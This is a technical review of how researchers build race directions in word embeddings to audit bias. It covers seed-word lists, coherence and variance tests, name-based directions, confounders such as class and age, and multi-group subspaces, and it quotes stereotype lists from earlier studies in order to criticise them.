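van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study. The original code wasn't public, so they wrote their own and settled many details by email with Antoniak. They could not match the original vocabulary size, counting 109,713 different words in the newspaper articles instead of 162,998, but they reproduced most of the results, including the variation among the six female lists.

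### Shuffling the pairs

Principal component analysis takes seed words in pairs. If the direction captures what separates the two groups, sensible pairs should produce one dominant component, which should be weaker when the words are paired at random. Antoniak and Mimno tested this by shuffling published lists and comparing how much variance the components explained before and after.

The test gave the expected result for the ten gender pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues. The original pairs produced one dominant component. It disappeared after shuffling, which created pairs such as herself/man and daughter/he but left mother/father and female/male intact by chance. In the newspaper embeddings, the original pairs put "herself", "her" and "pregnant" at one end of the direction and "his", "himself" and "baseball" at the other. After shuffling, "father", "mother", "son" and "aunt" were all at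 the same end. The component was still related to gender or family, but it no longer separated women from men.

Social class gave the opposite result. Kozlowski and colleagues' lists include pairs such as rich/poor and richest/poorest, and shuffling them produced a component that explained more variance than the one from the original pairs. One possible reason is that shuffling matched superlatives with other words, as in luxury/poorest and richest/inexpensive, and a component can explain more variance by picking up this difference in grammatical form. The superlative comes second in the first pair and first in the second, so the two differences point in opposite directions along any line that separates superlatives from other words. Both still add to the explained variance because squaring removes the sign.

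van der Togt and colleagues confirmed both patterns. In their version of the shuffled gender direction, "she" and "his" were the two highest-ranked words.

For race, it is often unclear which words to pair. "Black" goes with "white", but "African" could go with "European", "American" or "caucasian". Lists of names have no natural order, so any pairing of them is arbitrary. This is presumably why Antoniak and Mimno found no significant difference when they shuffled name lists. Subtracting centroids avoids the problem because it needs no pairs.

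### Similarity and coherence

Two further tests apply to whole sets of words. Set similarity is the cosine between the centroids of the two sets. If it is high, the sets occupy nearly the same place in the embedding, and little is left to build a direction from. Coherence measures how far apart the sets lie along the direction that the researcher built from them:

1. Build the direction, for example by subtracting one set's centroid from the other's.
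2. Rank every word in the vocabulary by its cosine with that direction.
3. Average the ranks of the words in each set.
4. Take the difference between the two averages and scale it to run from 0 to 1.

A score near 1 means that almost the whole vocabulary lies between the two sets.

For comparison, Antoniak and Mimno generated artificial sets, each containing a random word and its four nearest neighbours. Among artificial sets of nouns from Wikipedia, the correlation between set similarity and explained variance was −0.67, so directions built from more similar sets tended to capture less of the variation. They reported similar trends in their other collections. When van der Togt and colleagues reproduced the study, they found the negative relationship in Wikipedia and the newspaper, but in the Goodreads reviews it was almost absent or slightly positive. Coherence, however, fell as set similarity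 rose in all the collections.

The table gives some of the original coherence scores. The first row comes from the newspaper embeddings and the rest from Wikipedia.

| First set | Second set | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| shop, restaurant, kitchen, cafe, store | sports, soccer, football, competitions, basketball | 1.000 |
| Career words | Family words | 0.933 |
| Asian: asian, asia, china | Caucasian: caucasian, white, america, europe | 0.910 |
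| Female: sister, mother, aunt | Male: brother, father, uncle | 0.909 |
| Female: countrywoman, sororal, witches | Male: countryman, fraternal, wizards | 0.375 |
| Asian surnames | Chinese surnames | 0.110 |
| Black surnames | White surnames | 0.050 |

A high coherence score shows that two lists of words differ, but the researcher still has to find out what they differ in. The direction comes from the same words that the test then ranks, so any two sets with clearly different contexts will end up far apart. Shops and sports get the highest score in the table. In the reproduction, a set of fragments from people's heights ("foot-8", "foot-7") scored 1.000 against a set of surnames. The score in the third row is therefore not evidence that the Asian and Caucasian words capture race as well as "mother" and "father" capture gender.

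A low score can mislead too. The lists containing "countrywoman" and "countryman" score only 0.375, even though their words differ in gender by definition. Some of the words, such as "sororal", are so rare that their vectors are probably noisy.

A more useful test would apply the direction to words that weren't used to build it. If a direction made from "black" and "white" also separated African American from European American names, that would be some evidence that it captured race and not only colour.

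### Surnames that cancel out

The score for Black and white surnames is 0.050 because the two lists of names are almost identical. Garg and colleagues selected 20 surnames for each group from a breakdown of American surnames by ethnicity. The Black and white lists share 19 names, including "harris", "robinson", "jackson" and "williams". The remaining name is "howard" on the Black list and "nelson" on the white one.

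The shared names cancel when the researcher subtracts the centroids:

(harris + robinson + … + howard)/20 − (harris + robinson + … + nelson)/20 = (howard − nelson)/20

The supposed race direction is just the difference between the vectors for "howard" and "nelson". The program rescales it to length 1, so its length doesn't show that 19 of the 20 names have dropped out, and every word in the vocabulary still gets a score.

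The same arithmetic explains the coherence score. The 19 shared names have the same rank in both sets, so the average ranks differ by one twentieth of the distance in rank between "howard" and "nelson". If coherence is a share of the whole ranking, it can't exceed 1/20, or 0.05, which is the published figure. The direction apparently separates the two names about as well as it could, and the result has nothing to do with race.

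Garg and colleagues noticed that the lists were nearly identical and that most people with the "Black" surnames were white, so they left Black Americans out of their study of a century of ethnic stereotypes. But the list of "Black" surnames is still in Antoniak and Mimno's collection, where someone could choose it based on its label.

The other surname lists work better but have limitations. Of the 20 Asian surnames, 15 are also on the separate Chinese list, and the other five are "cho", "kim", "shah", "khan" and "singh". Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the list is mostly Chinese, so their findings on stereotypes of Asians are largely about people with Chinese names.

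Surnames also have other meanings, especially after the researcher converts them to lower case. "Hong" is half of "Hong Kong", and "castro", on the Hispanic list, will often mean the Cuban leader in texts from the later twentieth century. Garg and colleagues found that the occupation most closely associated with white surnames in Google News was "smith". They realised that the embedding had placed the word near other surnames because it is a common surname itself, and excluded it from their statistical comparisons.

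### Places in a list of racial groups

Manzini and colleagues wanted to compare three racial groups at once, so they arranged their words in sets of three. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, print five sets:

| Group | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | african | black | africa | africa |
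| Caucasian | caucasian | caucasian | white | america | europe |
| Asian | asian | asian | asian | asia | asia |

Antoniak and Mimno print a version of the list with a sixth entry for each group, with "america" for Caucasian and "china" for Asian. Because two versions are in circulation, researchers who cite the same source could build different directions.

The longer version has six entries for Asian people but only three different words. Its centroids are

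Asian = (3 × asian + 2 × asia + china)/6

Caucasian = (2 × caucasian + white + 2 × america + europe)/6

Place names make up half the weight on each side. A direction between these centroids will probably put "Beijing" toward the Asian pole and "Washington" toward the Caucasian one, even in an embedding of texts that never mention race. Geography alone could explain much of the coherence score of 0.91.

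"America" is also an odd word to use for white people in this study. Manzini and colleagues trained their embedding on posts by Reddit users from the United States, and took their stereotypes from research on African Americans and Asian Americans, who are also American. They warn that their word lists depend on American data, may not suit other countries, and may sometimes be subjective.

### When a stereotype defines the group

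Manzini and colleagues' second set of lists contains roles:

- Black: slave, musician, runner, criminal, homeless
- Caucasian: manager, executive, redneck, hillbilly, leader, farmer
- Asian: doctor, engineer, laborer, teacher

The vocabulary comes from published research on stereotypes. For Black Americans, the sources include a study of criminal stereotypes and racial profiling and another of how African American adolescents use music. For white Americans, they include the book *The Redneck Manifesto* and a study that compared stereotypes of minority managers with the image of a successful manager.

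In their own method, these role words are stereotypes to test, and the colour and regional terms define the groups. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak print the two kinds of list separately, and WEFE also keeps them apart. But Antoniak and Mimno include the role lists among their seed sets and test "Black roles" against "white roles" as a way to represent race. This makes the argument circular, because the researcher puts "criminal" at the Black pole and then finds that crime words lie near it.

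With vectors of length 1, a word's dot product with itself is 1. "Criminal" has a weight of 1/5 in the centroid for Black, so being on the list adds 0.2 to its dot product with the centroid difference. Words with similar vectors, such as "felon", get most of the same increase. The score would therefore show an association between Black people and crime even if the texts contained none.

The direction would also mix race with social position. "Slave" and "homeless" differ from "manager" and "executive" in wealth and power, so a direction from the first pair to the second would probably order many words by status. "Redneck" and "hillbilly" move the white end partly back toward poverty, but they don't make it clearer what the direction measures.

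Yet the role lists do well in the statistical tests. Antoniak and Mimno compared them with lists of typically Black and white first names from a study of politically slanted wikis. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the role lists were less similar to each other than the name lists were, and the direction built from them explained more variance. Writers use first names in similar ways whatever the person's race, while words for slaves and managers appear in very different sentences. Choosing seeds by explained variance would therefore favour the stereotypes over the names. This advantage may not be stable, since van der Togt and colleagues found that the positions of these two comparisons changed from one collection to another, and some collections lacked the words.

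### Directions for something else

None of the tests above checks which difference a word list has captured. Sedoc and Ungar (2019), in *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, show that a reasonable list can easily capture the wrong one. They used contextual representations from the language models ELMo and BERT, so even a list of two words yielded enough vectors for a principal component analysis.

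The first component separated "man" from "woman" cleanly when they were the only words used. When Sedoc and Ungar added "boy" and "girl", it separated adults from children and did not separate "boy" from "girl" at all. When they instead added "Mary" and "John" to "man" and "woman", it separated names from ordinary nouns.

This happened because they analysed all the vectors together. The first component follows the largest difference among them, and adults and children evidently differed more than males and females. Centring each pair on its own midpoint, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, should remove much of the problem. The midpoint contains what the two words share, such as adulthood for "man" and "woman" or childhood for "boy" and "girl", so subtracting it leaves mainly gender. Manzini and colleagues also centre each of their sets of three. Without that step, their list might well give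 a direction from people ("african", "caucasian") to places ("africa", "america").

Centring can't correct a pair whose words are poorly chosen. The components that Sedoc and Ungar computed from "male" and "female" in ELMo failed to separate "man" from "woman". They explain that writers seldom use "male" and "female" for people in general, and apply them to animals ("the male parrot") or to exceptions ("the male model"). Pairs also need to be tested again in each new model, since "Mary" and "John" separated "man" from "woman" well in ELMo but had been among the least accurate pairs in Bolukbasi and colleagues' static embedding.

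The mix of words also matters. If a researcher combines a few pronouns with a long list of names, the names will usually dominate the component because they outnumber the pronouns. Likewise, 50 first names would outweigh "black" and "white" in the same list. Sedoc and Ungar got better results by splitting mixed lists into groups of similar words, treating each group separately and combining the results.

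They tested only gender words. For racial names, they recommend deciding which names to keep and how to pair them with a method by the sociologist Michael Gaddis, who studied which race people perceive from a name. That would at least base the choice on people's perceptions, independently of the embedding under audit.

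## Why colour, ancestry and regional terms do not share one axis

Averaging several word pairs into one race direction makes sense only if all the pairs contrast the same thing. Schröder and colleagues require every seed word to have a counterpart in the other group that differs from it only in group membership, as "she" differs from "he". English has hardly any such pairs for race, because most of its race words come from words for colour and geography.

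### What else each pair contrasts

The words "black" and "white" differ in more than race, and subtracting one word's vector from the other's keeps all of those differences. The table lists non-racial differences for four of the pairs Kozlowski and colleagues used, along with words that might score high or low because of them.

| Pair | Contrast besides race | Words it may misplace |
|---|---|---|
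| black/white | One colour with another | coal, snow |
| African/European | One continent with another | Nairobi, Brussels |
| African/caucasian | A regional word with a term from racial classification | safari, suspect |
| Afro/Anglo | One word-forming element with another | hairstyle, Saxon |

"African" and "European" aren't used in parallel ways. American writers often use "African" in the phrase "African American". Unless the program joins that phrase into a single token before training, the vector for "African" reflects both the continent and an American minority. Hardly anyone writes "European American", so the vector for "European" contains very little about white Americans.

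The words in the African/caucasian pair also differ in the kinds of text they appear in. "Caucasian", which comes from eighteenth-century racial classification, is common in police descriptions, medical papers and official forms, while "African" appears in every kind of text. A word such as "suspect" could end up near the white pole because it appears alongside "caucasian" in police descriptions. "Caucasian" can also refer to the Caucasus, the region between the Black Sea and the Caspian.

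"Afro" and "Anglo" usually occur as the first part of a longer word, as in "Afro-Caribbean" and "Anglo-Saxon". If the program keeps hyphenated words whole, it treats only the standalone uses as "Afro" or "Anglo". "Afro" alone usually means a hairstyle. "Anglo" alone can mean a white American who isn't Hispanic, or be part of a company name, such as that of the mining group Anglo American.

"Man" and "woman" are both common singular nouns for an adult human, so subtracting one embedding from the other leaves mostly gender. The match isn't perfect, because "man" has the extra senses described earlier, though "he" and "she" have fewer. These unwanted differences are small compared with the difference in gender, but they may well be larger for race words.

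In a footnote to an early version of their article, Kozlowski and colleagues argue that race is multidimensional in embeddings because it is multidimensional in culture, and say that they restrict themselves to the line from black to white. But their word list averages colour terms, regional terms and prefixes into that line.

### A calculation with three meanings

A toy case shows what the averaging does. Suppose difference vectors have only three components, for ancestry, colour and geography, and that two pairs come out as

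black/white = (1, 2, 0)

African/European = (1, 0, 2)

Each pair has one unit of ancestry, which the researcher wants, and two units of something else. Their cosine is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 0 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 1/5 = 0.2

which puts the two differences 78 degrees apart. Two gender pairs might look more like (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), with twice as much of the wanted meaning as of the unwanted one. Their cosine is 0.8.

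The average of the two race pairs is (1, 1, 1), which becomes (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) when rescaled to length 1. A word purely about colour, (0, 1, 0), scores 0.58. A word purely about ancestry, (1, 0, 0), gets the same score, so nobody could tell from the scores which word relates to race.

The mix of pairs changes the result. With four colour pairs to one regional pair, the average is (5, 8, 2)/5, and the pure colour word scores 8/√93 = 0.83.

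| Pairs in the average | Ancestry word | Colour word | Geography word |
|---|---|---|---|
| black/white only | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0 |
| One of each | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Four black/white, one African/European | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.21 |

A four-to-one ratio is plausible, since four of the seven pairs in the Kozlowski list are forms of "black" and "white". But the toy case represents that list somewhat unfairly, because the four forms are not all equally associated with colour. "Blacks" nearly always means people, though "whites" can also mean egg whites or laundry, and many publications now capitalize "Black" only when it refers to people.

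Principal component analysis makes the problem worse and harder to notice. With one pair of each kind, the first component is the same as the average and explains 60% of the variance. With four colour pairs and one regional pair, it explains 81%, and the pure colour word now scores 0.88. A researcher who judged the lists by explained variance would prefer the second, although it mainly measures colour.

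Adding different kinds of pairs does help. If each of n pairs had one unit of ancestry and two units of an unwanted meaning of its own, a pure ancestry word would score

1 / √(1 + 4/n)

If each word pair's difference vector combines the same ancestry component with an unwanted meaning twice as large, and the unwanted meanings are orthogonal to ancestry and to each other, then the cosine similarity between the average difference and the ancestry direction is 0.45 for one pair, 0.58 for two, 0.80 for seven and 0.91 for twenty. It rises because averaging n pairs divides each unwanted meaning by n but leaves the ancestry component at full size. Averaging can therefore remove only the unwanted meanings that the pairs do not share, so repeating the colour contrast in four spellings does not dilute colour.

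Every pair may share some unwanted meanings. If the training texts describe Black people as poorer than white people, then black/white, African/European and any list of names will all contain some contrast in wealth, and averaging the pairs won't remove it. A researcher studying stereotypes may want to keep that contrast, since it is part of what the audit is meant to detect. But the contrast can't then serve as independent evidence that the direction represents race.

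### Terms that change with place and time

The meanings of race words also vary with where and when people wrote the texts. In Britain, "Asian" usually means someone with family roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh. In the United States it more often brings to mind people of Chinese, Korean or Vietnamese descent, although the official category includes South Asians. The mostly Chinese surnames that Garg and colleagues used for Asian Americans would therefore be a poor match for the word "Asian" in a British newspaper.

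In South Africa, "coloured" is an official population category, and many people of mixed ancestry use it for themselves. Elsewhere it is an outdated and usually offensive word for Black people. A researcher who added the word to the Black pole when studying South African news would merge two groups that the country's statistics count separately. Regional terms also differ there. Apartheid-era signs used "European" to mean white, and "African" appears in "South African", which applies to citizens of every race.

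Even within the United States, records classify "Hispanic" in different ways. For decades, federal forms treated it as an ethnicity and asked about race separately, so a person could be Hispanic and white, or Hispanic and Black. Other records put it in a single list with racial categories. *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name* (2018) uses Florida's register of nearly 15 million voters, which lists "Hispanic" alongside "Non-Hispanic White" and "Non-Hispanic Black" and groups Indian Americans with Pacific Islanders.

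In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the categories for federal statistics, merged the separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity into one. "Hispanic or Latino" became one of seven categories on the same level, and people may choose more than one. The office also added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, whom the old definitions had counted as white. A researcher who put "Arab" and "European" at the same pole would have followed the federal definition before the change but contradicted it afterwards.

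Word lists also become outdated. American newspapers used "Negro" as the standard term until the late 1960s, and "African American" became common only around 1990. Terms chosen for their use in one decade may be rare or hostile in another, and an embedding trained on a century of text averages all of a term's uses into one vector. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* cites this kind of variation as a reason to start from names, because racial discrimination depends on social categories that vary by context and have no fixed definition.

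### Separating the senses of "black"

One possible remedy is to keep the word "black" but give each of its senses a separate vector, as sense embeddings do. Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022) tested such embeddings in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*. They identified the senses with WordNet, a dictionary database that has separate entries for "black" as a colour and as a racial group.

The researchers wrote templates that make the intended sense of "black" clear and filled them with pleasant and unpleasant adjectives. The racial sense appears in sentences such as "Black people are friendly" and "Black people are arrogant", and the colour sense in descriptions of an elegant or ugly black dress. Four templates with five pleasant and five unpleasant words produced 733 test cases. The researchers scored two static sense embeddings, LMMS and ARES. For comparison, they averaged all the sense vectors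 of "black" to imitate an ordinary static embedding. A score of 0 would mean no bias.

| Embedding | All senses averaged | Racial sense | Colour sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMMS | 5.36 | 4.64 | 1.64 |
| ARES | 5.40 | 5.67 | 4.83 |

In LMMS, the racial sense is far more biased than the colour sense, as expected if the prejudice concerns people. In ARES, the gap is small and the colour sense still scores 4.83, so giving each sense its own vector didn't separate their associations very well.

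The averaged vector for "black" in LMMS scores higher than either the racial sense or the colour sense. This may be because the average also includes WordNet's many other entries for the word, such as those for wicked deeds, disastrous days, hopeless prospects and dirt. These senses are unpleasant by definition, and each had the same weight in the average as the racial sense. If they explain the higher score, part of what looks like racial bias in an ordinary embedding comes from phrases like "a black day for the company". The vectors can't show whether those phrases have anything to do with attitudes to Black people, which is a question for historians of the language.

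Zhou and colleagues tested the same sentences on contextual language models. Here the score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher likelihood, minus 50. The smaller version of BERT scored 10.19 for the racial sense and −6.64 for the colour sense, so it preferred the stereotype in about 60% of the racial pairs and 43% of the colour pairs. The larger version scored −17.59 and −8.88, so it preferred the pleasant sentence in most pairs for both senses. SenseBERT, a variant trained to recognize broad classes of word meaning, scored 14.81 for the racial sense and −2.96 for the colour sense in its smaller version, and 0 and 9.84 in its larger one. Context clearly changes the scores, but without a consistent pattern, and four templates are too few to say much about the models.

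Nationality words such as "Japanese" are similarly ambiguous, because they can refer to a people or a language. The researchers compared sentences about Japanese people being nice or stupid with sentences about the Japanese language being easy or difficult, and did the same for 15 other words. The language sense scored slightly higher than the nationality sense in both static embeddings, at 8.23 against 7.01 in LMMS and 7.38 against 5.75 in ARES. A nationality word's distance from pleasant words may therefore partly reflect how hard people find the language.

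Sense embeddings don't yet provide a better race direction. A researcher would have to separate the senses of both "black" and "white" before subtracting one vector from the other. The test sentences cover "black" but not "white". Neither LMMS nor ARES has vectors for the personal names in WEAT, so Zhou and colleagues had to leave out the standard test for race. They also warn that their templates reflect American norms.

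### Names in place of race words

Another remedy is to replace the race words with names. Dev and Phillips (2019) used names in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* because they could not count on finding good word pairs for race. They worked with the 100,000 most frequent words in a GloVe embedding trained on 4.57 billion words of Wikipedia.

They first tested the idea on gender, where they could check the result. They took ten common male names and ten common female names, avoiding ambiguous ones such as "Hope", and subtracted one group's centroid from the other's. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.81 with a direction built from pairs like he/she. Two unrelated directions in 300 dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so the names captured much of the same difference as the pairs, though the two directions were still 36 degrees apart.

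Dev and Phillips then built one direction from Hispanic and European American names and another from African American and European American names. The words most closely aligned with the first direction were mainly other names, followed by words such as "latino" and "hispanic", which Dev and Phillips took as confirmation that they had found the right direction. "Drugs" and "illegal" were also close to it. The words closest to the African American direction included several slang terms for African Americans.

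They also tested the directions on names they had held back. They used half the names in each group to build a direction v of length 1 and removed that direction from every word vector w:

w′ = w − (w · v)v

They then ran WEAT on the other half of the names with pleasant and unpleasant words and averaged the results over three splits of the lists.

| Names compared | Effect size before removal | Effect size after removal |
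|---|---|---|
| European American and African American | 1.80 | 0.43 |
| European American and Hispanic | 1.46 | 0.48 |
| Young and old | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The drop in the first two rows is good evidence that each direction captures something common to the whole group of names, not just the names on the list. It doesn't identify what the names have in common. Dev and Phillips could compare the names with "he" and "she" for gender, but they had no trusted word pairs for race, which is why they had turned to names.

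Many of the most common Hispanic names were rarer in Wikipedia than European American names, and the embedding represented them less well. Dev and Phillips therefore chose names that were frequent in Wikipedia, which probably favours the names of politicians, athletes and other people with their own articles.

### Comparing name lists across three embeddings

Most researchers had chosen their race words by intuition. In *Anchoring race*, Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus (2026) aimed to use measurement instead. They compared several categories of race words, including names from different parts of the world, and scored them with two statistics.

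Pairwise directional consistency measures how close to parallel the difference vectors in a list are. The simplest such measure is the average cosine between every two difference vectors. In the toy case, one colour pair and one regional pair would give 0.2. The axis coherence score uses principal component analysis to assess how well the differences line up along a single axis. Its closest equivalent in the toy case is the share of variance that the first component explains, which is 60%.

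Repeating a pair raises both kinds of score, because a pair and its copy have the same direction. In the toy case, the average cosine rises from 0.2 to 0.68 when the list contains four copies of black/white and one African/European. As with Antoniak and Mimno's coherence score, a high value doesn't show what the list has captured, so a researcher also needs evidence from outside the embedding.

Ohamadike and colleagues looked for that evidence in two ways. They repeated the measurements in three embeddings with different cultural backgrounds:

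- Google News, which is mostly American
- a South African embedding by Mafunda, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *A word embedding trained on South African news data*, who used 1.3 million news articles from 2018 to 2021
- an embedding based largely on Wikipedia, as a general-purpose comparison

Twenty-six people at institutions in the Global North and South also rated how strongly they associated each name with Africa or Europe. The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

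Names worked well for building race directions. The best lists set sub-Saharan African names, from countries such as South Africa, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Kenya, against European ones. They gave more stable directions than the other categories, worked better across the three embeddings, and had the strongest correlations with the human ratings. The national lists gave such similar directions that one could replace another. American names generalised less well. Capital letters mattered here too, as "Thabo" was more stable than "thabo" in the two embeddings that keep them.

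One likely reason for the weaker result for American names is that Black and white Americans share many first names. Another is that the distinctive ones, such as "Lakisha", are probably rare in South African newspapers. Few Europeans have a South African name such as "Thabo", and such names seldom mean anything else in English.

But the human ratings were about Africa and Europe, not race, so the correlation shows that the direction places names roughly where people would place them on a map. In terms of the toy case, using names removed colour from the direction but kept geography, so "Nairobi" and "Brussels" may still end up at opposite poles. The correlation is also weaker evidence if the rated names were used to build the direction. Dev and Phillips avoided this circularity by testing on names they had held back.

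How much geography matters depends on the study. In South African news, "Thabo" and a name like "Pieter" can belong to two South Africans whom apartheid law put in different racial categories, so the contrast is close to what a local researcher would want. In American news, someone named "Thabo" is usually a foreigner. A direction that works in all three embeddings may for that reason be a poor measure of how American writers treat Black Americans. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, uses the African and European names to test whether whiteness acts as the default in these embeddings.

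### What else people read from names

Social scientists who use names in experiments have long worried that people infer more than race from them, and class is the best-documented example. These experiments usually assume that the names differ only in perceived race. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) draws on five studies, with a total of 11,530 responses, that contradict this assumption.

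In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate by name, human raters judged Black-coded names to be of lower status 56% of the time. Language models asked the same question did so between 0% and 93% of the time, depending on the model, but none ever judged a white-coded name to be of lower status. The models' answers are weaker evidence than the human ones, because they may come from the same associations that the test is meant to measure.

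A word like "welfare" could therefore lie near the Black pole of a race direction because of race, class or both. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare names that differ in perceived race but match in perceived status. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides data that would help, with ratings of perceived race for 1,000 American first names and of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of them. However, the matched names would be an unusual selection, since perceived race and status tend to go together.

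Age is another confounder. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, tested 228 American names and found that most strongly suggest an age, and that people are much more likely to perceive the older-sounding ones as white. Dev and Phillips similarly found that names popular in the early 1900s were associated with words for old age in their embedding. If the white names in a word list sound older than the Black names, the resulting direction would partly reflect age.

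Gender gets in when the lists are unbalanced. If 15 of 20 names on one list are women's names and only 10 of 20 on the other, the centroid difference contains a quarter of the average difference between women's and men's names:

15/20 − 10/20 = 1/4

Matching the numbers solves this for names with a clear gender, but matching is harder for names whose usual gender differs between countries. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Andrea" and "Nicola", which Italian parents tend to give to boys and German parents to girls. Many Chinese names lose their gender associations when written in the Roman alphabet.

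Religion and nationality are hard to remove because they are often what makes a name distinctive. A Nigerian list might include "Ibrahim", a common Muslim name, and "Emmanuel", a biblical name that Europeans also use. The balance between such names would affect how close the African pole lies to words about Islam. Surnames have a similar problem with nationality. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* compares how language models associate Hispanic, Asian and white surnames with competence. Hispanic surnames were less associated than white ones with the topic of competence, including both competence and incompetence. One suggested explanation is that the models link Hispanic surnames more strongly with geography and foreignness.

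Distinctive names also leave out many people in the group they are meant to represent. Gautam and colleagues cite a study that compared the predictions of name-based software with the self-reported race of nearly 20,000 social science authors, most of them in the United States. The software misclassified between 55% and 75% of people who identified as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African, but fewer than 10% of those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean. Most of the Black authors evidently didn't have names that the software recognized as Black. A race direction built from names like "Darnell" and "Lakisha" therefore represents a minority of Black Americans, and those who share their names with white Americans have no influence on it.

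Gautam and colleagues argue that names are a better indicator of how others perceive someone than of how that person identifies. This suits an audit of stereotypes, which concern perception. But an employer reading a résumé often has only the name to go on, while a journalist writing about Darnell Smith usually knows much more about him. The vector for "Darnell" comes mostly from sentences like the journalist's, about particular people, and many of those will be about football or music because that is what those people do.

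## Measuring more than two groups

A race direction has two ends, so it can represent only two groups. A researcher who also wants to study Asian or Hispanic people might place their words on the line from Black to white and read off the positions. A triangle shows why this can mislead. Suppose the centroids of three groups lie at these points:

- Black (−1, 0)
- white (1, 0)
- Asian (0, 1.73)

The triangle is equilateral, so each centroid is 2 units from both of the others. The line through the Black and white centroids is horizontal, so projecting onto it keeps the first coordinate and drops the second. The Black centroid scores −1, the white centroid 1 and the Asian centroid 0. The Asian centroid looks neutral, though it is as far from the other two as they are from each other. Moving it to (0, 100) would not change its score.

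A word that stereotypes Asian people would lie near the Asian centroid and so also score about 0, the same as a word with no link to any of the three groups. An audit that used only this line would count the word as unbiased.

In real embeddings the triangle is seldom equilateral, and the third group lands somewhere other than the exact middle. If L is the distance between the Black and white centroids, and p and q are the Asian centroid's distances from them, its position measured from the Black end is

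(p² + L² − q²) / 2L

The position depends only on the difference between p² and q², so a position near the white end means that the Asian centroid is closer to the white centroid than to the Black one. It could still be far from both.

### How many dimensions the groups need

Let g₁ to gₖ be the centroids of k groups and m their average. Subtracting m from each centroid gives vectors that add up to zero:

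(g₁ − m) + (g₂ − m) + … + (gₖ − m) = 0

Subtracting the mean of k group centroids from each centroid gives k vectors that sum to zero, so at most k − 1 of them are linearly independent. Two centroids always fit on a line and three on a plane, while four need three dimensions unless they happen to lie on one plane.

If k groups are all equally far apart, their differences are spread evenly over k − 1 dimensions. Any single direction in that space then captures 1/(k − 1) of the squared spread between the groups, which is half for three groups and a third for four. Better seed words can't raise that share while the groups remain equally far apart.

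### A race subspace

Manzini and colleagues replaced the line with a subspace, in four steps:

1. Write several defining sets, each with one word per group, such as "black", "caucasian" and "asian".
2. Average the vectors in each set and subtract the average from each of them.
3. Pool the centred vectors from all the sets and compute their principal components.
4. Keep the first few components as the race subspace.

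With two groups, this is the method of centred pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for gender. With three, each set of words spans a plane, and the plane can differ from set to set. The five race sets that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak print contain nine different words. Once centred, the sets can span up to seven dimensions, four from the words for people and three from the names of continents. A researcher who keeps two components assumes that the centred sets lie mostly in one plane.

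Manzini and colleagues then removed the subspace from the embedding in two ways, both adapted from the 2016 work on gender. Hard debiasing takes the vector of each supposedly neutral word, subtracts its projection onto every component of the subspace, as Dev and Phillips did with a single direction, and rescales the result to length 1. A further step, called equalizing, moves the words in each defining set so that they are all equally close to every neutral word.

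Suppose we add a third dimension to the triangle above for meanings unrelated to race. A word at (0, 0.6, 0.8) leans toward the Asian centroid. Removing only the Black–white line doesn't change the word, because its first coordinate is already 0. Removing the triangle's whole plane leaves (0, 0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 0, 1) and no longer leans toward the Asian centroid.

Soft debiasing applies a linear transformation to the whole embedding instead of removing part of it. The program searches for a transformation that changes the dot products between words as little as possible while shrinking the neutral words' projections onto the subspace. The researcher chooses a number, λ, that sets how much weight the shrinking gets.

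Manzini and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the subspace. With three groups, the ends of each component don't belong to particular groups, so a researcher can't list the words at each group's extreme as they could on a line between two groups. In the equilateral case, every direction in the plane explains the same variance, so small variations in the data determine which component comes first.

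They also found that a word can still have the same stereotyped neighbours after its projection on the subspace has been removed. In a test adapted from Gonen and Goldberg's work on gender, they identified the 500 words most biased toward each religious group and counted how many of these were among the 100 nearest neighbours of each profession. Before debiasing, the counts correlated with the professions' original bias at 0.77 to 0.93, depending on the group. After three components were removed, the correlations were still 0.71 to 0.83.

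### Mean average cosine distance

To check the results, Manzini and colleagues needed a score that works for any number of groups. They devised MAC, which they called mean average cosine similarity, although it measures distance. For a target word t and a set A of attribute words, the program computes

S(t, A) = average of 1 − cos(t, a) over the words a in A

MAC is the average of S over all target words and all attribute sets. For race, the targets are words for the three groups and the attributes are the stereotyped roles. A MAC of 1 means that the cosines average zero, which Manzini and colleagues treat as the absence of bias.

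| Embedding | MAC for race | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.892 | 0.108 |
| After hard debiasing | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| After soft debiasing | 0.985 | 0.015 |

Hard debiasing removed about 31% of the mean average cosine (MAC) and soft debiasing about 86%. But MAC is a poor measure of bias because, as *The SAME score* (2022) points out, it doesn't contrast the groups with one another, unlike WEAT.

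Suppose the only attributes are crime words. If they have a cosine of 0.3 with "black" and −0.3 with "white", the distances are 0.7 and 1.3, and MAC is 1, the ideal score, even though crime words are closer to "black". If both cosines are 0.1, MAC is 0.9, which counts as biased, even though crime words are equally close to both groups. The original 0.892 could therefore partly reflect that race words and role words both describe people.

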